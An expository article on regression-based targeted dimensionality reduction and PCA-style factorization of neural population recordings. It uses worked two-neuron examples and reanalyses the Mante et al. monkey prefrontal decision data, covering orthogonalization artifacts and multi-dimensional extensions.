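# Regression-based targeted dimensionality reduction and unsupervised decomposition of population activity

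## Population activity and the two ways of summarising it

Neuroscientists use targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) and unsupervised factorization to summarise recordings from many neurons. Both methods replace hundreds or thousands of firing patterns with a few numbers for each moment of the recording. TDR starts with variables the experimenter already knows, such as the stimulus an animal saw, and uses regression to find how the neurons' activity changes with each one. Unsupervised factorization splits the activity into parts by a statistical criterion, without using labels, and the researcher then works out what the parts mean. The two methods can summarise the same recording very differently.

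### Activity as a vector

Population activity is the activity of many neurons treated as one vector, an ordered list with one entry per neuron. If three neurons fire at 12, 5 and 30 spikes per second, their population activity at that moment is (12, 5, 30), a point in three-dimensional space. As the rates change over a few seconds, the point traces a path. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) uses the same construction for any number N of neurons, which gives an N-dimensional space that can't be plotted directly when N is greater than three.

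A recording is then a table with one row per time step and one column per neuron. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, describes dimension reduction as replacing this table with one that has the same rows but far fewer columns, where each new column holds a sequence of activity that many neurons share. For example, if the rates of three neurons vary together so that the path stays in a plane, two numbers are enough to locate each point on it.

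Many analyses use activity averaged over trials, where a trial is one run of the task. A task variable is a quantity that the experimenter sets or records on each trial, such as stimulus strength or choice, and a condition is one combination of values of the task variables. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed an experiment in which monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Six possible first frequencies and two possible decisions make 12 conditions. For each neuron and condition, the researchers averaged the spikes over trials and smoothed the result into a firing rate that varies with time. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it also removes anything else that differs between trials of the same condition, such as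 a lapse of attention. It also lets researchers pool neurons recorded on different days. The 832 prefrontal neurons in this data set come from many sessions, so the vector of their firing rates describes a population that nobody recorded all at once.

### Neurons that respond to several variables

A single neuron in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that takes part in decisions and working memory, usually responds to several task variables at once. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described this property, called mixed selectivity, in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*.

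Two made-up neurons illustrate the difficulty. Let the stimulus s be +1 (right) or −1 (left), and let the choice c take the same values. Neuron A fires at 20 + 6s + 2c spikes per second, and neuron B fires at 20 + 2s + 6c.

| Stimulus | Choice | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 28 | 28 |
| right | left | 24 | 16 |
| left | right | 16 | 24 |
| left | left | 12 | 12 |

The spike count of a cortical neuron commonly varies from trial to trial by about the square root of its mean, here some four or five spikes in a second. A count of 26 from neuron A therefore suggests a rightward stimulus but does not indicate the choice. The count of neuron B usually indicates the choice, since it should be near 28 for a rightward choice and near 16 for a leftward one. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* likewise reports that, in real prefrontal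 recordings, the firing rate of one neuron does not identify the state of any single function. Researchers used to work around this by selecting the neurons that passed a significance test for one variable and averaging their responses. Kobak and colleagues object that this discards much of the fine structure of the responses.

In neurons A and B, the effects of stimulus and choice add. A neuron that fires only when a rightward stimulus is paired with a leftward choice needs another term, the product of s and c. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* compared regressions with and without such a product to sort neurons into pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity. Nonlinear mixing may be rarer than its prominence in theories of flexible behaviour suggests. The recordings in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* contained only a limited amount,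 with somewhat more in prefrontal than in parietal cortex.

The proportion of neurons found to encode more than one variable varies widely between studies. *Differential clustering of visual and choice- and saccade-related activity* reports that 49% of 493 neurons in macaque area V3A and 54% of 292 neurons in macaque area CIP carried both visual and eye-movement signals. In the marmoset hippocampus, 162 of the 174 neurons that encoded any of the tested variables encoded more than one (*Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* gives the breakdown by cell type). Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, found a far lower share in the hippocampus of freely exploring mice, where 19.0% of the selective neurons appeared selective for two or more variables. The marmoset and mouse studies differ in species, behaviour and statistical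 test, so the gap has no single explanation.

The test alone can substantially change how many neurons seem to have several selectivities. A mouse moves fast when it runs, so a neuron tuned to running will also seem tuned to speed. When Pospelov and colleagues controlled for such correlations, the number of neurons with several selectivities fell from 1,480 to 868 (41.4%). Most of the drop came from rules fixed in advance, such as giving locomotor state precedence over speed. Both selectivities survived the control in 92.7% of the 260 pairs of related variables that no rule covered. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on a decision about which of two nearly identical labels to keep.

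### Projection, regression and principal components

An axis is a direction in the space of population activity. To project activity onto an axis, one subtracts each neuron's mean rate, multiplies the difference by the axis's weight for that neuron, and adds up the products, which gives one number per moment. For example, an axis might weight neurons A and B equally, at 0.707 each so that the axis has length one. When stimulus and choice are both rightward, both neurons fire 8 above their mean of 20, and the projection is 0.707 × 8 + 0.707 × 8, or about 11.3. When both are leftward, it is about −11.3. In the two conditions where stimulus and choice disagree, the deviations of +4 and −4 cancel and the projection is 0, so this axis doesn't distinguish those two conditions, even though the activity of the two neurons together does.

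Linear regression with several variables offers a way to choose an axis. It models the rate of each neuron as a baseline plus a sum of terms, one coefficient times the value of each variable:

rate = β₀ + β₁ × stimulus + β₂ × choice

The coefficients minimise the squared error. For neuron A, they are 6 for the stimulus and 2 for the choice. For neuron B, they are 2 and 6. The stimulus coefficients of all neurons form a vector, here (6, 2), called the encoding direction of the stimulus. It describes how population activity changes when the stimulus changes. The encoding direction of the choice is (2, 6).

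Fitting the variables in one regression matters because they are usually correlated. An animal that performs well chooses the side of the stimulus on most trials. Suppose stimulus and choice agree on 90% of trials, and a third neuron responds only to the stimulus, with activity 20 + 6s. Regressing its activity on choice alone gives a coefficient of 4.8, although choice has no effect on it. Regressing on both variables gives the correct coefficients, 6 for stimulus and 0 for choice. This correction relies on the trials where stimulus and choice disagree, so if the animal never made an error, no calculation could separate their effects. The regression also cannot correct for a variable that nobody measured.

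An encoding direction does not isolate its own variable either. Projecting the activity onto the stimulus direction (6, 2), scaled to length one, gives 6.3s + 3.8c, because this direction overlaps with the choice direction. Weights in the proportion 3 to −1 would cancel the choice term exactly. They form a decoding direction, which is the set of weights that best predicts a variable from population activity.

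Linear regression can also miss strong tuning. A neuron that fires only in the middle of a track has a slope near zero against position, however strongly position drives it. Pospelov and colleagues measured how often linear methods miss such dependencies by comparing linear correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent. Correlation detected 54% of the dependencies that mutual information found, and only 30% for head and body direction. Regression can recover such tuning if the researcher suspects its shape and adds suitable terms.

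Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use task variables. It finds the axis along which population activity varies most, then the axis of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table that records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each axis. If the four conditions are equally frequent, neurons A and B each have a variance of 40, and their covariance is 24. The first principal axis then weights the two neurons equally and accounts for 64 of the total variance of 80. This axis, which merged two conditions in the projection above, depends equally on stimulus and choice. The second axis weights the neurons with opposite signs and reflects the difference between stimulus and choice, so neither axis isolates either variable, although together they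 retain all of the variance.

The mixing gets worse when firing rates also change over time. If both neurons also fire 15 below their usual rate in the first half of every trial and 15 above it in the second half, whatever the condition, the leading axis accounts for 97% of the variance. Its value still depends on time, stimulus and choice together, but by far the most on time.

Real recordings resemble this case. In the four data sets from monkeys and rats that Kobak and colleagues analysed, activity that was the same in all conditions made up 65–90% of the signal variance. For the 832 neurons of the vibration task, six principal components captured 69% of the variance and showed strong changes over time, with stimulus and decision mixed in. Two components built from regression coefficients, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, captured 22%. Comparing six components with two is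 uneven, but the regression components clearly did not show what the neurons were doing for most of the trial. They also did not fully separate stimulus from decision, since some decision-related activity appeared in the stimulus component and some stimulus-related activity in the decision component.

### Starting from variables or from a criterion

The supervised strategy starts from a list of variables and looks for each of them in population activity. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* is a typical case. It fixed three variables in advance (the number of rewards on offer, whether the animal accepted, and the reward it could expect), regressed the firing of every unit on them, and used the coefficients across units as axes. TDR does the same and then makes the axes perpendicular. Each axis is labelled with a variable from the start, but a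 signal that is not on the list gets no axis. Zimnik, An and colleagues point out in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* that such methods are of no use to a researcher who cannot work out the right labels beforehand.

Unsupervised methods use a chosen criterion to split population activity into factors, each with a pattern across neurons and a time course, and the factors are interpreted afterwards. PCA uses variance, independent component analysis uses statistical independence, and sparse component analysis, which Zimnik and colleagues introduced, favours factors that are active only some of the time. The criterion matters a lot because accurate reconstruction does not determine the factors. For example, the two principal axes of neurons A and B can be rotated by any angle and still reproduce the firing rates just as well. Zimnik and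 colleagues similarly note that many estimates of the factors are statistically valid but not equally easy to interpret, and that those from PCA are often as mixed as the neurons themselves.

How much a mixed axis matters depends on what one takes a factor to be. Under what Humphries calls the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool for making sense of complicated data, and a mixed axis is at worst awkward. Under the strong principle, dimension reduction uncovers the true signals with which the circuit computes, so a mixed axis misrepresents those signals.

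Artificial neural networks pose the same problem because their units also respond to several seemingly unrelated properties, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes the activity of both neurons and artificial units as vectors. Researchers again either use linear probes to look for labelled properties or use sparse autoencoders to learn unlabelled directions.

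### Misses and inventions

A miss is structure in the system that the method does not capture. Humphries gives the example of "soloist" neurons, whose activity is independent of the majority's. A method that keeps only shared patterns discards soloists as noise, although modelling work suggests that in visual cortex they may be the neurons that respond most consistently to a stimulus.

An invention is structure in a method's output that is absent from the system or comes from the method's own assumptions. The right angle between principal axes can be an invention if a researcher takes it as evidence that the neurons encode two signals at right angles. As Bayones and colleagues stress, PCA imposes that angle by construction. It returns axes 90 degrees apart for these neurons even though their encoding directions, (6, 2) and (2, 6), are about 53 degrees apart.

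Researchers can count both misses and false positives in simulated data because they know which relationships are real. Pospelov and colleagues generated 500 artificial calcium signals, which imitate the slow fluorescence that microscopes record from active neurons, and tied each signal to exactly one of 20 behavioural variables, so only 5% of all pairs were real. Standard tests that treat successive samples as independent missed few of the real pairs, but just 6–13% of the pairs they reported were real. The rest were false positives, which arose because two slowly drifting signals often resemble each other by chance. A test that compared each signal with time-shifted copies of itself reached 99% precision for continuous variables when the signals were strong and reliable. Nobody has a full list of the real pairs in a living brain, so evidence of a miss or a false positive has to come from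 controls, a rival method applied to the same data, or an intervention.

A poor fit is a different failure, in which the summary reconstructs the activity badly, though what it leaves out may be only noise. The two regression components account for 22% of the variance, but this does not show that either axis is in the wrong place. They do leave out some activity that is not noise, since the activity common to all conditions is a regular part of what the neurons do. By contrast, the principal axes of neurons A and B fit the activity perfectly but do not separate anything.

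A method can report a real signal that the system does not use. Suppose a researcher can read an animal's choice from neurons that have no influence on the decision. The reading is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the animal decides by means of those neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) separate these claims when they grade evidence about artificial networks in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A researcher can show that a feature is accessible by recovering its value from the activity to a stated accuracy, but showing that the network uses it requires changing the feature and finding that behaviour changes through the pathway in question.

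## Regression axes in monkey prefrontal cortex

TDR comes from an experiment in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of the same patch of dots. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) examined how the brain uses one feature to guide a decision while ignoring another that is just as visible. Many studies of attention had suggested that sensory areas weaken the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this idea, the researchers had to measure the motion, colour and choice signals separately, but single prefrontal neurons carried mixtures of them.

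### The task and the recordings

At the start of each trial, the monkey looked at a central point whose shape and colour indicated the context, meaning whether motion or colour mattered on that trial. Two targets appeared, followed by 0.75 seconds of moving red and green dots. After a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, the monkey reported its choice by looking at one of the targets. In the motion context, the correct target matched the direction in which most dots moved, and in the colour context it matched the more common dot colour.

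The strength of both features varied randomly from trial to trial. For monkey A, one of the two animals, motion strength averaged 5%, 15% or 50% in either direction, and colour strength averaged 6%, 18% or 50% towards red or green. Six motion levels, six colour levels and two contexts make 72 combinations. The irrelevant feature favoured the wrong target about half the time, and the monkeys largely ignored it. This design suits regression, which can separate the effects of two variables only if they are not perfectly correlated. Colour and choice are closely linked in the colour context but only weakly linked in the motion context.

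Monkey A completed 163,187 trials in 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 in 60. The researchers recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to select and produce eye movements. They analysed 388 single-unit responses, each from one neuron, and 1,014 multi-unit responses, each of which pools the spikes of several nearby neurons. The two kinds gave equivalent results, so the researchers combined them. Like the vibration recordings described earlier, most of these responses came from separate sessions, so they cannot show how the neurons fluctuated together on a single trial.

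### From recordings to four axes

The first step of TDR is a regression for every unit i and every time t in the trial. It models the unit's normalised firing rate on trial k as

r(k) = β₀ + β₁ × choice(k) + β₂ × motion(k) + β₃ × colour(k) + β₄ × context(k)

Choice and context each take one of two values, while motion and colour are signed strengths. The fit uses correct and incorrect trials from both contexts and produces separate coefficients for each unit at each time. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* applies the same equation to artificial networks.

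The equation has no product terms, so it cannot represent a motion response that appears in only one context. The motion coefficient would average such a response over the two contexts. Mante and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within each context and found that the two sets of axes spanned largely the same subspace.

The second step collects the coefficients of one variable across all N units into a vector:

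β_motion(t) = (β₂ of unit 1, β₂ of unit 2, …, β₂ of unit N)

This vector is the encoding direction of motion at time t. Choice, colour and context each have one too.

The third step removes noise with PCA. The researchers averaged each unit's responses within conditions, using correct trials only, and computed the principal components of these averages. If u₁ to u₁₂ are the first 12 components, written as column vectors of length one, the denoising matrix is

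D = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u₁₂u₁₂ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying a coefficient vector by D keeps the part that lies within the 12 components and deletes the rest. The reasoning is that many units and conditions contribute to the leading components, whereas errors in estimating one unit's coefficient mostly fall outside them.

This step is unsupervised, so it can remove most of the vector for a variable that has a weak effect on the population. The number of components also matters. In the previous section, neurons A and B had encoding directions of (6, 2) for the stimulus and (2, 6) for the choice. If a researcher kept only their first principal component, which weights both neurons equally, D would turn both vectors into (4, 4), and no later step could separate stimulus from choice. Twelve components let the vectors differ in many more directions, but there is no general rule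 for the right number. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, a study of human frontal cortex, repeated its analysis with 2 and 20 components as well as 12. *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex* omitted the PCA step for its 128 neurons.

The fourth step reduces each variable to one vector. Of all the denoised vectors for motion, one per time point, TDR keeps the longest:

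t* = the time at which the length of Dβ_motion(t) is greatest

The motion vector is then Dβ_motion(t*). The time t* can differ between variables because choice signals usually peak later than stimulus signals. A single vector summarizes a variable's signal well only if the pattern across units stays roughly the same while its strength changes.

The fifth step makes the vectors perpendicular by QR decomposition. The four vectors become the columns of a matrix B, which the algorithm factors as

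B = QR

The columns of Q are the four axes, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. R is a triangular matrix of the coefficients needed to rebuild the original vectors from the axes. The first axis points along the first vector. Each later axis is the corresponding vector with its components along the earlier axes removed, rescaled to length one. Mante and colleagues put choice first, so their motion axis points along the component of the motion vector perpendicular to the choice axis.

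Finally, TDR projects the averaged population activity x(t) of each condition onto each axis q:

p(t) = qᵀx(t)

Each condition now has four values at each time point, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Plotting two or three of these values against each other shows the condition's path over time.

### What the axes showed

While the dots were visible, activity moved steadily along the choice axis away from its starting point, in opposite directions for the two choices. One would expect this gradual movement if the population accumulates evidence. The movement also resembles the choice-related signals that earlier studies found in similar tasks.

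Motion and colour moved population activity away from the choice axis. Stronger motion moved activity further along the motion axis, in a direction that depended on which target the motion favoured. These displacements had largely disappeared by the time the dots were turned off, whereas the choice signal remained. Mante and colleagues interpreted the displacements as momentary evidence, which the population adds up along the choice axis.

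A signal can seem to fade on a fixed axis because the pattern that carries it has changed. To check for this, the researchers estimated new motion, colour and context axes at each time while the dots were shown. The new axes captured a similar amount of variance to the fixed ones, with a similar rise and fall, which supported the view that the signals were transient. However, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) later found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that the signals persist in other dimensions.

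Most surprisingly, in monkey A the strongest irrelevant motion moved activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of intermediate strength did. Yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the animal's choices, while the weaker relevant motion had a large effect. The irrelevant signals were somewhat smaller than the relevant ones, but the reduction seemed too small to explain the behaviour. This suggests that both features reach the prefrontal cortex and that the selection between them happens there, although later analyses dispute that the reduction was too small.

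The directions of the choice, motion and colour axes barely changed with context, and the paths for the two contexts were separated along the context axis. The stable directions also counted against two other explanations, in which the brain rotates either the motion pattern or the choice pattern so that the two line up only when motion matters. To confirm that TDR could distinguish these possibilities, the researchers simulated populations that followed each model and analysed them in the same way. The simulated paths differed as the models predicted.

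At many time points, the four axes explained more of the differences between conditions than the principal components did. Like the two regression components in the vibration task, they missed activity that changed with time in the same way in every condition. This matters little when comparing relevant and irrelevant motion, because a change common to both conditions cancels out.

To test reliability, Mante and colleagues randomly split the trials into two halves, computed axes and paths from each, and used one set of paths to predict the other. Over 20 such splits, one half explained an average of 94% of the variance in the other, in both monkeys. This figure is a lower bound on the reliability of the full result, because each half contained only half the data. Noise in the recordings therefore had little influence on the paths. The test cannot detect bias in the method, because both halves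 went through the same regression, denoising and order of orthogonalization, and any distortion from those steps would appear in both and count as agreement.

### What orthogonalization does to overlapping patterns

TDR, like PCA, forces its axes to be at right angles. If the variables' activity patterns overlap, this constraint changes at least one axis, and the order of the variables determines which. This can happen with as few as two neurons.

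Let c be the choice and k the colour, and suppose that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A change of one unit in c changes the activity by (1, 0), and a change of one unit in k changes it by (0.8, 0.6). Both patterns have length one, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Relative to their means, the neurons fire at

neuron 1 = c + 0.8k

neuron 2 = 0.6k

With choice first, the choice axis is (1, 0). The colour pattern has a component of 0.8 along that axis. Removing this component leaves (0, 0.6), which rescales to the colour axis (0, 1). Projecting the activity onto the colour axis gives 0.6k. Because variance scales with the square of the signal, this axis keeps 0.6², or 36%, of the colour signal's variance. The other 64% lies along the choice axis.

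With colour first, the colour axis is (0.8, 0.6), and it keeps the entire colour signal. Removing the shared part from the choice axis leaves (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6 and normalizes to (0.6, −0.8). The choice signal's projection onto this axis is 0.6c, so choice is reduced by the same factor as colour was when choice came first. From the same neurons, a researcher might therefore report a weak colour signal if choice came first, or a weak choice signal if colour did.

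Orthogonalization also leaves the first axis mixed. With choice first, only the colour axis changes, so the choice readout is still c + 0.8k. Suppose the dots have just appeared, the colour signal is at k = 1, and the animal has not begun to decide, so c = 0. The choice readout is then 0.8. In a plot, the animal would appear to be well on its way to a choice, although the readout comes entirely from colour.

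Weights that read out choice without colour must give 1 for the choice pattern and 0 for the colour pattern, so they are (1, −1.33). The colour weights must do the reverse, so they are (0, 1.67). The angle between the two sets of weights is about 143 degrees, which is far from orthogonal.

| Procedure | Choice weights | Choice readout | Colour weights | Colour readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice first | (1, 0) | c + 0.8k | (0, 1) | 0.6k |
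| Colour first | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6c | (0.8, 0.6) | k + 0.8c |
| Separating weights | (1, −1.33) | c | (0, 1.67) | k |

The separating weights are decoding directions for this noiseless population. Real neurons are noisy, and because each set of weights has a length of 1.67, independent noise of equal size in the two neurons would reach the readout with about 2.8 times its original variance. The colour weights also point in the same direction as the colour axis from the first row. With choice first, the colour axis was therefore already free of choice, although its signal was smaller, and only the choice axis mixed the two variables. With more than two variables, only the last axis is sure to be free of all the other variables.

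The matrix R contains the information that the axes leave out. When choice is placed first, its off-diagonal entry in this example is 0.8, the overlap between the two patterns. Reporting this number, or the correlations between the original coefficient vectors, would let readers see how much the QR step changed those vectors.

### The colour signal in monkey F

Mante and colleagues reported how strongly the regression coefficients for different variables correlated across units, and the correlations differed greatly between the two monkeys. In monkey A, none was stronger than 0.26. In monkey F, the correlation between the colour and choice coefficients was 0.85, so units that fired more for one choice also tended to fire more for colours that favoured it.

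If the coefficients of each variable average about zero, their correlation approximately equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Monkey F's correlation of 0.85 then corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, and the colour axis would keep roughly 28% of the colour signal's variance after the choice component is removed, which is slightly more extreme than the two-neuron example. Monkey A's correlation of 0.26 would leave 93%, so orthogonalization removed little.

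The colour axis of monkey F explained only a small fraction of the variance, as expected from these numbers. Most of the colour pattern lay along the choice axis, because orthogonalization assigned the shared part to that axis first. The small fraction therefore does not mean that the animal's prefrontal neurons carried little information about colour. A reader who saw only the orthogonal axes would miss the colour signal along the choice axis or mistake it for part of the choice signal.

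The researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering for colour in this monkey. Under the early-filtering hypothesis, relevant evidence pushes activity straight along the choice axis, so the colour and choice patterns should match closely, as they did. But colour also had a weak effect along the colour axis in both contexts, which the hypothesis does not predict. The evidence against early filtering therefore comes from two animals for motion and one for colour.

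### A network with known inputs

Nobody knows the true motion and colour patterns in a monkey's cortex, so the recordings cannot be used to check whether regression found them. Mante and colleagues also trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, to do a version of the task. The network received separate motion, colour and context inputs and had to produce +1 or −1 to indicate its choice. Its connection strengths showed exactly how each input entered the network, so the researchers could compare the regression vectors with the true directions.

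The choice vector closely matched the direction along which the network stored its accumulated evidence. The motion vector matched the true motion input in the colour context, when motion was irrelevant. In the motion context, it pointed largely along the choice axis, because the network was adding up motion evidence in that direction and a binary choice variable cannot account for a total that grows gradually. The motion vector computed from all trials was the average of the vectors from the two contexts. The colour vector followed the same pattern.

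This result suggests that colour evidence the population had already accumulated, rather than the colour input itself, may be another reason monkey F's colour and choice coefficients were correlated. But the same effect should have occurred in monkey A, where the correlations were low, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the animals.

Even after orthogonalization, the choice and motion axes together defined a plane that contained most of the network's true motion input. Within that plane, the true input had a substantial component along the direction in which the network stored evidence. The QR step removed this component from the motion axis along with the accumulated evidence, so the right angle between the two axes was a product of the method.

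The network ignored irrelevant inputs despite this overlap. In each context, it had a row of nearly stable states, called a line attractor, where activity stayed once the input ended. The position along the line represented the accumulated evidence. A brief pulse of input pushed activity off the line, and the network's internal dynamics then brought it back, though not necessarily to the same place. The net distance it moved along the line was the dot product of the input and the selection vector, a second direction that changed with context.

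In the two-neuron example, let the line run along (1, 0), and let a pulse of colour push activity by (0.8, 0.6). When colour is irrelevant, the selection vector must be perpendicular to the colour input. With the appropriate scaling, it is (1, −1.33), the same weights that separated choice from colour in the table. The pulse first moves activity 0.8 along the line, but the dot product of the selection vector and the pulse is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so activity returns to where it started. When colour is relevant, the selection vector lines up with the input, for example at (1, 0.75). The dot product is then 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, so activity ends up 1.25 along the line, further than the 0.8 the pulse alone had pushed it.

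The researchers found the selection vector by analysing the network's connections. TDR does not estimate such a direction and did not yield one in the monkeys. The mechanism is therefore a hypothesis about the prefrontal cortex, supported by the similarity between the network's paths and the recorded ones. The similarity was imperfect because the network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, whereas the monkeys' signals faded along their axes before the dots disappeared.

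### Later versions of the method

Optimal TDR replaces the sequence of steps with a single optimisation that finds all the vectors. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* introduced it for recordings from monkeys that decided whether to hold their gaze for several seconds in exchange for juice. According to the paper, denoising and orthogonalization in the original method each move the vectors away from the regression solution, and no later step corrects for this. Optimal TDR minimises the squared error between the averaged firing rates and the rates that the task variables predict, while keeping the vectors perpendicular. It also gives more weight to conditions with more trials, which matters in this task because the monkeys almost never refuse the largest offers.

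For the two-neuron example, with equal numbers of trials in every condition, the joint solution is a choice axis of (0.89, −0.45) and a colour axis of (0.45, 0.89). Each axis keeps 80% of its own signal's variance, so the loss is split equally, and the order of the variables no longer matters. Both readouts are still mixed, at 0.89c + 0.45k for choice and 0.45c + 0.89k for colour. Optimal TDR finds the best perpendicular axes, but perpendicular axes cannot fully separate patterns that overlap. The researchers dropped the perpendicularity constraint when they measured how similar the patterns were, because it would have forced the similarity to be zero.

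They also averaged activity over periods fixed beforehand, instead of choosing the moment at which a vector is longest. The axis for the size of the offer came from the half second in which the offer was visible, and the axes for choice and expected reward came from the period after it. Averaging already reduced the noise, so they did not use PCA for these fixed axes. Restricting the data to a few components would also have distorted their significance tests, which compared each axis with random directions drawn from the space that the data occupied. In a smaller space, the tests would have overestimated the probability of finding such an axis by chance.

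An axis estimated from one period can still miss a signal in another. In the orbitofrontal recordings, the projection onto the offer axis no longer distinguished large offers from small ones 1.5 seconds after the offer appeared. When the researchers ran a separate regression for each time bin, they found a second offer pattern, weaker than the first and quite different from it, that lasted for about three seconds.

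Many researchers still use QR decomposition, often to display a result established in another way. *Loss of neuronal population organization links pathology to behavior*, which concerns a model of Alzheimer's disease, applies PCA to the average responses, then uses regression to find one direction for colour and one for shape. It makes these directions perpendicular for plotting, and uses a separate, cross-validated decoder to measure how much information the neurons carry.

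Other studies use the same algorithm with different variables. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* includes the probability that the better option has switched, which the animal must infer from its rewards. The regression also includes response direction, chosen object, reward and several other variables, which reduces the risk of attributing their effects to the inferred probability.

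Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, used TDR with one axis for colour and two for eye movements. Their monkeys switched between three tasks that shared parts. In two of the tasks the monkeys judged colour, but they had to report red with an eye movement to the lower right in one and to the upper right in the other. Comparing these two tasks could therefore separate colour from the movement used to report it. In both tasks, prefrontal activity moved first along the colour axis and then along the movement axis that the task required.

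The main evidence that the tasks shared a colour pattern came from a classifier, not from these axes. Tafazoli and colleagues trained it to read colour from prefrontal activity in one task, and it still performed better than chance in the other. This test does not require the colour and movement patterns to be perpendicular, and its result does not depend on which variable comes first.

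## Three later analyses of the same prefrontal recordings

Mante and colleagues concluded that motion and colour signals in the prefrontal cortex fade before the dots disappear, and that irrelevant evidence is too strong there for earlier filtering to explain the monkeys' choices. Later studies fitted other models to the same recordings and reached different conclusions on both points. The disagreements therefore come from the methods and from how each study prepared the recordings.

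### Several dimensions for each variable

Earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that the single axis TDR gives each variable is enough. In rodents making a decision, neurons fire one after another in an order that depends on the choice, and in monkeys the pattern that encodes a decision can change over time. Aoi and Pillow (2018), in *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data*, therefore allowed each variable to have several patterns. Their model describes the activity on one trial as

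Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + x_P W_P S_P + noise

Y is a table of firing rates on one trial, with one row per neuron and one column per time bin, and x₁ to x_P are the values of the P task variables on that trial. Each column of W₁ is a pattern across neurons, and each row of S₁ is the time course of one of those patterns. The number of patterns is the variable's rank, or dimensionality. A variable of rank one has a fixed pattern that only grows and shrinks, while a variable of rank two can start with one pattern and move to another.

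A low rank also reduces noise. Monkey A's recordings contain 762 units and 15 time bins of 50 milliseconds, so a separate regression for every unit and bin needs 11,430 coefficients per variable, while a rank-three model needs 2,331 numbers. Unlike the PCA step in TDR, the low-rank model simplifies each variable's coefficients separately and keeps at least one pattern even for a weakly encoded variable. It doesn't force the patterns of different variables to be perpendicular, although the researchers orthogonalized them for plotting.

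The Akaike information criterion determines how many patterns each variable gets. It equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower values are better, so an extra pattern must improve the fit enough to justify its parameters. Testing every combination would take too long, since six variables with up to 15 dimensions each give more than 11 million models. Aoi and Pillow use a greedy search instead:

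1. Fit a model with one dimension per variable.
2. For each variable in turn, fit a model that gives this variable one more dimension and leaves the others unchanged.
3. Keep the model that lowers the criterion most, and repeat from step 2 until no addition lowers it.

They tested the search on simulated populations of 100 neurons whose true dimensionality they knew. With few trials, it tended to find too few dimensions. The best of their fitting procedures usually found the right number even with 50 trials, when each neuron appeared in only about 20 of them. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method fits, which favours the method, but replacing the Gaussian noise with Poisson counts, which resemble spikes more closely, barely changed the results.

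Aoi and colleagues applied the method to the prefrontal recordings, with choice, context, motion and colour as variables. They added the absolute strength of motion and of colour because some neurons responded more strongly to evidence in one direction than in the other. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A.

The extra dimensions showed that information about the stimulus lasted throughout the recorded period instead of fading. Motion activity first moved outwards along one direction and then rotated into others. Suppose a motion signal keeps a constant length of 1 while its pattern turns by 90 degrees. Its projection on the original axis falls from 1 to 0.71 halfway through the turn and to 0 at the end. A researcher who looked only at this axis would report that the signal had vanished. The first direction of movement resembled the TDR axis, so TDR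 had captured the early part of a real signal but not its later rotation into other directions.

This result seems to contradict the 2013 control, in which the motion signal faded about as much along axes re-estimated at each moment as along the fixed ones. If the motion pattern had only rotated, the re-estimated axes should have followed it.

How the control measured variance may explain part of the conflict. Mante and colleagues expressed the variance as a percentage of the total variance across conditions at each moment, and this total grows as the choice signal builds up. If the variance due to motion stays at 10 while that due to choice grows from 10 to 90, motion's share falls from 50% to 10%, although the motion signal has not weakened. Orthogonalization is a less likely cause, because Aoi and colleagues also removed the main choice dimension before plotting and still saw the motion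 signal persist. In their direct comparison, signals were stronger in the larger subspaces at nearly all times, but they used the fixed axes, so the conflict with the re-estimated axes remains unresolved.

### Finding the turns without labels

To find out when the patterns changed, Aoi and colleagues applied an unsupervised method, sequential PCA, inside each labelled subspace. It takes the path of activity from its start up to time t and finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of it. As t increases, this share grows until the path turns, and then falls. The time of the peak marks a transition, and the best direction at that time becomes the first axis. The algorithm then subtracts the activity along this axis and repeats the process on what is left.

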